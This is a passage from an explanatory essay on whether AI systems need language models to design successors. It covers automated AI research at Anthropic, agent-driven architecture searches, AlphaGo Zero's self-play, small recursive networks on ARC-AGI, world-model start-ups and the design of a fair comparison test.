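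Having Claude rate Claude is another weakness, for the same reason as with the Gemini judge in SIMA 2. But a rater that is consistently too generous could still show the trend correctly, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be rating noise. The absence of the top level is consistent with METR's interviews. Chan and Huamani quote METR as finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

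### Experiments with a goal that people set

Language models do best at research when someone else has chosen the goal and the way to score it. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while getting the same result. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

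Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem from safety research, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in compute. However, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

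Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's answer better 64% of the time. This shows improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher had made a poor choice.

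Tests outside the laboratories have found similar results. Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

### How agents search for an architecture

None of these measurements shows whether a language model could design a successor of a different kind. The closest evidence comes from agents that search for new neural network architectures. Such an agent proposes a design, writes the code, trains a small network, reads the score and tries again. Karpathy's autoresearch, a common test bed for this work, lets an agent do the same with the code that trains a small language model.

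*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) divides the search among five agents. The planner can call a second agent to examine the data, or propose several architectures to train in parallel, each with a rationale and a training recipe. Another agent turns the proposals into code. Once the system finds a promising network, it splits the network into stages and designs alternatives for them. The final version trains for at most 24 hours.

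In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), the agent that supplies ideas receives a list of fixed requirements, such as the number of weights, and may also receive earlier designs with their training logs and scores. Its instructions are to propose clearly distinct designs or targeted changes to existing ones, and to assume that no earlier design has reached the best possible performance. The task, the scoring method and the measure of success stay fixed.

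The search can produce many designs that work. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, the fixed-memory replacement for ordinary attention used in many conversions. They count 105 of the resulting designs as state of the art, about one in 17 experiments. Their best design improved on DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does.

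### From small networks to large ones

Agents have to judge most designs by training very small versions, because training compute grows much faster than network size. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per weight, so a network with 300 times as many weights also needs 300 times as many tokens, and training it takes 90,000 times as much compute. An agent can try 90,000 designs at 10 million weights with the compute needed to test one at 3 billion.

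The danger is that the best small network may not be the best large one. Here are two imaginary designs whose loss falls towards different floors, with the part above the floor halving for each tenfold increase in size:

| Weights | Design A (floor 2.0) | Design B (floor 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| 100 million | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 billion | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| 10 billion | 2.13 | 1.98 |

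A search that compares designs only at 10 million weights discards design B. Training each finalist at three or more small sizes and fitting a curve to the results would reveal B's lower floor, provided that the curve keeps its shape at larger sizes. For a new kind of network, there are no earlier results to show whether the curve will do so.

Chance adds to the problem when an agent tries many designs. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, but their measured losses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest measured loss will be about 0.03 below the average. Retraining the finalists from new random weights removes this false advantage, and testing them at a larger size checks for both problems. AIRA-Compose, an architecture search from May 2026, used 11 agents and a 24-hour budget. It produced 14 architectures and included tests at up to 3 billion weights, which is large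 for this kind of research but less than a thirtieth of the 100 billion weights in the LLaDA2.0 conversion.

### Invention or recombination

Most of these designs are new arrangements of parts that people had already invented. In *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026), for example, agents build networks by stacking known types of block. The networks learn to solve equations such as those for fluid flow. One winning stack has an attention block followed by a wavelet block, a convolution and a Fourier block.

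That study also ran the search with agents that follow fixed rules instead of using a language model. On one of the five problems, a regression in one dimension, the language-model agents' three winning networks had errors of 4.29%, 4.19% and 4.04%. The rule-based agents' winners had errors of 4.10%, 3.96% and 4.10%, slightly better on average. The language-model agents produced more varied stacks and suited them to the problem, almost always starting with a Fourier block when the solution consisted of smooth waves. The rule-based agents also favoured Fourier blocks on those problems.

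Three runs on one problem are weak evidence of how the methods compare in general. But there are only 3,750 ways to stack four or five blocks of five types, not counting the settings within each block, and a simple program can search a space that small without a language model's knowledge. A language model should have more of an advantage where the agent writes its own code and can try almost anything, as in the search by Xu and colleagues. Even in that search, the people running it had chosen linear attention as the subject.

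Some of the gains may come from better training settings rather than from the architecture. The planner in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* proposes a training recipe with every design, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could run the same agent twice with the same budget, once with freedom to change everything and once with the architecture frozen. If the second run gained as much, the improvement would have come from tuning the training settings.

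The set-up also favours small changes. An agent that sees earlier designs with their scores, and has to beat them after a short training run, has a strong incentive to adjust the best design so far. It would discard a design like B in the table above, and probably the kind of learner that Javed expects to get worse before it gets better. Results from these short tests with a fixed score may therefore underestimate what the same models could invent with more time.

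How much this matters depends on how different the successor has to be. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. Anthropic grants that more data and compute may not produce research judgement, and that getting past this limit might require replacing the transformer with a new architecture, but it considers that outcome unlikely.

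Research is still the role that depends least on the successor's design, but the architecture searches haven't yet produced a learning system based on a principle that people hadn't already described. There is good evidence that language models speed up work on their direct descendants, but little that they could originate a different kind of successor.

### Whether experiments will hold the researchers back

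Even a very capable research agent has to wait for its experiments. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives scores for a research agent on machine-learning contest problems after different amounts of time:

| Problem | 3 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading chemical structures from images | 16.4 | 81.0 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| Recommending clothes to shoppers | 29.0 | 30.8 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
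| Classifying harmful brain activity | 24.2 | 27.9 | 28.5 | 28.2 |

On the first problem, the agent's results depended almost entirely on how much time it had to run experiments. On the other two, giving it 24 times as much time improved the results only slightly, so the agent apparently lacked a good enough idea. More computing power would help only where the limit is time to run experiments.

People who expect experiments to limit the gains often picture a fixed sequence of steps. If researchers spend 40% of a project working and 60% waiting for results, cutting their working time to zero makes the project only 1.67 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives larger gains because it assumes extra thought can make up for scarce compute, for instance through smaller and better-chosen experiments. In that model, ten times the labour makes discovery 3.2 times as fast, and the speedup has no upper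 limit as labour grows.

Greenblatt's version, which Kwa uses, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Doubling the pace of research then takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays the same. But compute is roughly tripling every year, which alone raises the pace by a factor of about 1.6. A shortage of chips or electricity would remove that part of the gain, and Anthropic lists both among the things that could slow progress.

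METR looked for limits that would prevent further acceleration of AI research at Anthropic and found none, according to Mowshowitz, who notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is evidence against an early limit for language models, whose experiments run entirely on computers. It is weaker evidence about robots that learn from their own experience. If practice in the physical world takes up 90% of the time in a robot project, researchers who did the rest instantly would make the project only 11% faster, unless they found a way for the robot to learn from less practice.

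## Systems built without a language model, and what a fair test would need

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, is still the best example of a very capable system built without any help from a language model. Language models of that time couldn't write useful code or training data, so they can't have contributed unnoticed in any of the four roles. DeepMind had also built earlier versions that learned from human games, which allows some comparison of learning with and without them.

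### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. DeepMind (2017) trained its first versions of AlphaGo on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two networks in those versions. One learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning, and the other learned to predict the winner from a given position. A search used both to look ahead. One version beat the European champion in October 2015, and a stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

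AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and trained without human games. Its single network takes a position and returns a probability for every possible move and a value that predicts who will win. Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each simulation followed promising moves to a new position, which the network then evaluated. The search favoured moves that had turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search had rarely tried.

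When a game ended, the network trained on its result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and on the share of simulations π that the search had given each move. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where the sum covers every move a. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on that move after finding that it leads somewhere good. Training then shifts the 10% towards 50%. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can find better moves still. This is similar to distillation, except that the teacher is the student's own network combined with a search.

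After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with 4 of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

That score is a poor measure of how much the human games helped, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues trained both network designs on the same set of games to isolate the effect of the design. A newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Using one network to choose moves and evaluate positions, instead of two, added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger than the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, so the new design could explain most of the difference.

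A better comparison used the same network design for both players and trained one only to predict human moves and the other only through practice. The human-trained player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in strength within 24 hours. The experiment therefore compares imitation alone with practice alone, whereas Patel's argument is about imitation followed by practice.

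AlphaGo Master is closer to that case. It had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm, but it started from human games and used some hand-written features of the position. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, on 29 million games, which beat Master 89–11. This shows that a program trained without human games could surpass the best one that started from them. It doesn't show that human games did any harm, because the two programs also differed in the hand-written features and possibly in training time.

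AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, some of which it later dropped in favour of new ones. But it learned in a different order. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, while AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### What made Go suitable

The program had the exact rules, so it could work out where any sequence of moves would lead. Searching ahead this way raised the final network's rating from 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 AlphaGo, to 5,185. An agent that has to learn how its world works can't look ahead as reliably.

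Every game also ends within 722 moves, and a simple program can tell who won, so self-play gives useful results from the start. People added a little more knowledge by designing the network for a grid and using the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, which turns each position into eight equivalent ones.

A program can also practise Go very quickly. If an average game lasted 200 moves, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take 12 years. DeepMind finished in three days, which would require playing about 1,500 games at once. A company can't run trials in parallel on one robot, and 1,500 robots would be expensive.

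AlphaStar, DeepMind's next famous game program, did use human data. It began by imitating recorded human games and reached the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. StarCraft hides most of the opponent's army and requires thousands of actions before anyone wins, so random play rarely leads to a sensible strategy. Learning from humans first can therefore be valuable in a harder game, but AlphaStar did this from recordings of play, without a language model.

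### Small networks that solve puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests allow a more direct comparison with language models, because both kinds of system attempt them. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Case and Danger explain that no two puzzles share a rule and that most people can solve most of them. ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1 because its puzzles usually combine several rules.

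Some of the best solvers without a language model are recursive networks, which apply the same few layers repeatedly. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 (*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, 2026). In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million weights. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

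Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the notes and the answer into one state, s. At each step they update every part of it by

s ← (1 − a)s + a × (new output),

where the rate a differs from part to part. Where a is 1, the network keeps only its latest output. Where a is 1/49, an output still has 54% of its original weight 30 steps later. The network has to read its answer from the slow parts, so a passing idea can't affect the answer until it has persisted for a while.

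| System | Uses a language model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | No | 40.3% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | No | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' network | No | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | No | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| AlexNot | Only to help build it | – | 13.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | Yes | 98.5% | 95.8% |

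The scores in the last two rows come from ARC Prize, which runs the tests. The Universal Reasoning Model is a larger recursive network that trained for longer, and its scores are based on only one attempt per puzzle. The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles, so small differences in score mean little. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, AlexNot's score is equivalent to solving 16, and the score of Glass and colleagues' network is equivalent to solving 10.

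When the Tiny Recursive Model appeared in October 2025, it beat several language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their weights. Language models have since moved far ahead. Their lead suggests that small recursive networks are not yet a substitute, but it is weak evidence that no system without a language model could do as well, because the budgets are so different. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and matched the Tiny Recursive Model's score (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Nobody has reported spending a frontier laboratory's budget on such a network.

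One new result suggests that systems built without a language model have room to improve. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, on a different set of puzzles. This year's winner scored 91.25%. Whether the new model counts as built without a language model depends on who or what made its training puzzles. If a language model wrote them, or wrote the programs that generate them, it supplied training data.

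The small networks also depend on knowledge that people built into them. On very hard Sudokus, Glass and colleagues' full design solved 91.2% of new puzzles. Without the averaging, it solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones, because it had memorised the training puzzles instead of learning to solve Sudokus. The averaging partly replaces prior knowledge.

The training data needs similar care. The Tiny Recursive Model's code made extra mazes by rotating and reflecting existing ones along with their marked shortest paths. When a maze had several equally short paths, the test used a rule to decide which one counted as correct, and a rotated or reflected path could break that rule. Accuracy fell from 84.6% without the extra mazes to 11.7% with them. After Glass and colleagues corrected the paths, the same kind of network reached 94.5%.

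### AlexNot and the interactive test

AlexNot has no neural network. It searches for its rules by variation and selection, and hand-written pattern detectors guide it towards likely ones. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costs $0.000035. Case and Danger say this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading entries of 2025, which scored about as well on hidden puzzles as AlexNot did on public ones.

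Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winning entry from 2025. The combination scored 31.53%, but that result doesn't count here because NVARC relies on a fine-tuned language model. AlexNot itself isn't a full example, because Claude helped build it. The help may have been minor, since two programmers could plainly write a search program without it, but nobody measured how much it mattered. Case and Danger present the project as a proof of concept and don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

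ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Language models hold the leading scores here too, although the games should suit a system that learns from experience. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% under the standard set-up. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% with an open language model whose weights weren't trained on the test games. It tried short sequences of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Case and Danger have so far only sketched how AlexNot might play.

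### Learning from video, play and abstract patterns

V-JEPA 2 is the best-known system that learns from video. Its prediction training used no text, and people gave the robot its goals as pictures. According to Transformer, the robot could move objects it had never seen before. This shows that a system can plan simple physical tasks without language, at least picking things up and putting them down. But Meta had to connect V-JEPA 2 to a language model before it could answer questions about videos. Coding assistants were also common when Meta's engineers built V-JEPA 2, so it isn't certain that they built it without using one.

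Dreamer learns a world model from its own actions. It compresses what it sees into a short code, learns to predict how the code and the reward will change after each action, then practises in the situations it predicts. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Dreamer was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. A first version of the paper appeared about six weeks after ChatGPT was released, so language models can't have contributed much.

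Collecting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, such as cutting wood, making tools and mining iron, and a beginner almost never completes them all by chance. The researchers therefore gave a reward for each of 12 milestones. So intermediate rewards can replace a head start in a task much harder than the five-token example, but people had to know the milestones in advance.

People normally write the rule that determines how a reinforcement learner changes after each experience. In DiscoRL, described in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a second network learned that rule. It received data from many agents playing many games, set what each agent should predict and which actions it should favour, and was itself adjusted to increase the agents' reward. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games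 and also did well on games that weren't used to learn it. This shows that a search without a language model can automate some AI research, although people chose what to search for and how to score it.

Training can also start with abstract data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with 1 billion weights on artificial strings of symbols, with rules like those for matching brackets. They then trained it on ordinary text, and it needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as a model trained only on ordinary text. A short program can generate such strings. Like the cellular automata discussed earlier, they contain structure worth learning but no facts about the world, so the model still had to learn those from human text.

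### Why R1-Zero and Absolute Zero don't count

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but several later systems with similar names did not. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began as a pretrained language model that could already solve some AIME competition problems. A network with random weights would have solved none and received no reward.

Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025) goes a step further by removing human-written tasks. The model writes small programming problems, tries to solve them, and runs the code to check its answers. But the experiments started with Qwen2.5 and other pretrained models, which had already learned to program from human code, so the "zero" refers to the amount of additional data.

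DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It is a more telling case because DeepMind had already shown that learning Go requires no human data, yet chose to start from a language model for mathematics. Like other developers' choices, this one doesn't show that there was no alternative.

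### What the new companies have raised and shown

Three companies are trying to build the kinds of learner that Sutton, Silver and LeCun have argued for. One of them, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest first investment round by a European start-up, according to Kahn. Its new head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, worked on AlphaStar and DiscoRL. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Transformer writes that Ineffable Intelligence has no product and probably won't have one for quite some time.

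LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) mentions late-May papers from LeCun's circle that supported the method in theory but found current models still brittle. In September, an AMI Labs vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". If that is right, world models that could be fairly compared with today's language models are still several generations away.

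Oak Lab is the hardest to assess. Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview with Sutton and Javed describes the lab's target as a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The introduction doesn't mention how much money the lab has raised or any results.

The funding shows that some investors take these ideas seriously, but neither the funding nor the lack of results after a year or less is evidence of whether the ideas work. Even a success might be hard to interpret, because the companies' engineers can use language models to write their code.

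### How to set up a fair test

A comparison between a system with a language model's help and a system with random weights mixes up two questions. The second system lacks today's language models, but it also lacks everything that people have written. A fair test would therefore need at least three versions of the same learner:

- one that can use today's language models in any role;
- one that starts by learning from human text, with no help from an existing model;
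- one that starts with no text at all.

Comparing the first two would show what today's models contribute, and comparing the last two would show what human text contributes. Patel and Sutton disagree on the second question.

The second version would need the kind of pre-2023 text described earlier. That text would still contain a little output from older models such as GPT-3, but probably too little to matter. Any captions, practice tasks and rewards should come from people, simple programs or the environment. So should the final scoring, since a language model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

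Removing help with research is much harder. The teams building the second and third versions would have to work without coding assistants, and few researchers would agree to that for years. They would also have to use older software, because programmers now write parts of many common libraries with a language model's help. An easier option is to remove the other three roles, record what the assistants did, and treat their contribution as time saved. Measurements like METR's could then give a rough estimate of how much longer the work would have taken without the assistants. Systems finished before about 2021 avoid this problem, which is why AlphaGo Zero is still useful evidence.

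The experimenters should report the cost twice, with and without the training of any existing model they used, and tune the settings separately for each version.

Finally, the test has to cover several budgets, because results at the smallest budget alone can't show whether the language model is required or only saves money. Suppose that a system built with a language model succeeds on 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% of tasks as its budget rises tenfold each time, and that one built without succeeds on 20% at the smallest budget. If the second system scores 60%, 80% and 90% at the larger budgets, it needs ten times the budget to match the first, and the language model provided a tenfold saving. If it scores 40%, 48% and 50%, more money has almost stopped helping, and the language model may be required for anything much above 50%.

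Here is what each claim predicts, with the studies that come closest to testing it:

| Claim | Predicted result | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | At the same budget, the system built with a language model does better | Web-text rewrites on FineWeb-Edu; robot policies with inherited weights |
| Cheaper | The system built without one reaches the same level, but needs more data or computing power | Ordinary training that catches up with distillation; conversions, if someone else paid for the original |
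| Required | The system built without one stops improving below the target, whatever its budget and settings | No direct test; the large gap on ARC-AGI-2 is consistent with this claim |
| Not required | A system built without one reaches the target | AlphaGo Zero at Go; Dreamer at collecting diamonds in Minecraft |

Some studies could fit more than one row. The robot policies that started from random weights did much worse, but the researchers tried only one training budget, so the result fits "cheaper" and "required" equally well. The rewriting study's forecast for very large budgets would put it in the third row, but none of its runs came close to testing that forecast.

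The ARC-AGI-2 scores are real, but the comparison is weak because the systems without a language model had tiny budgets. Training several larger versions of the 76-million-weight model on puzzles made without a language model's help would show whether its score keeps rising. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, would test all the systems on puzzles they hadn't trained on.

Theorem proving would be a better test of the disagreement over hard problems with rare rewards. A proof checker can judge every attempt without a language model, and an agent can practise as fast as its chips allow. The version without text would start with random weights, a list of axioms and very easy theorems, and move on to harder theorems as it improved. The experimenters would have to choose the theorems, or write a program that generates them, and give the same list to all three versions. Otherwise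 one version could do better because it practised on a better list rather than because of its starting point.
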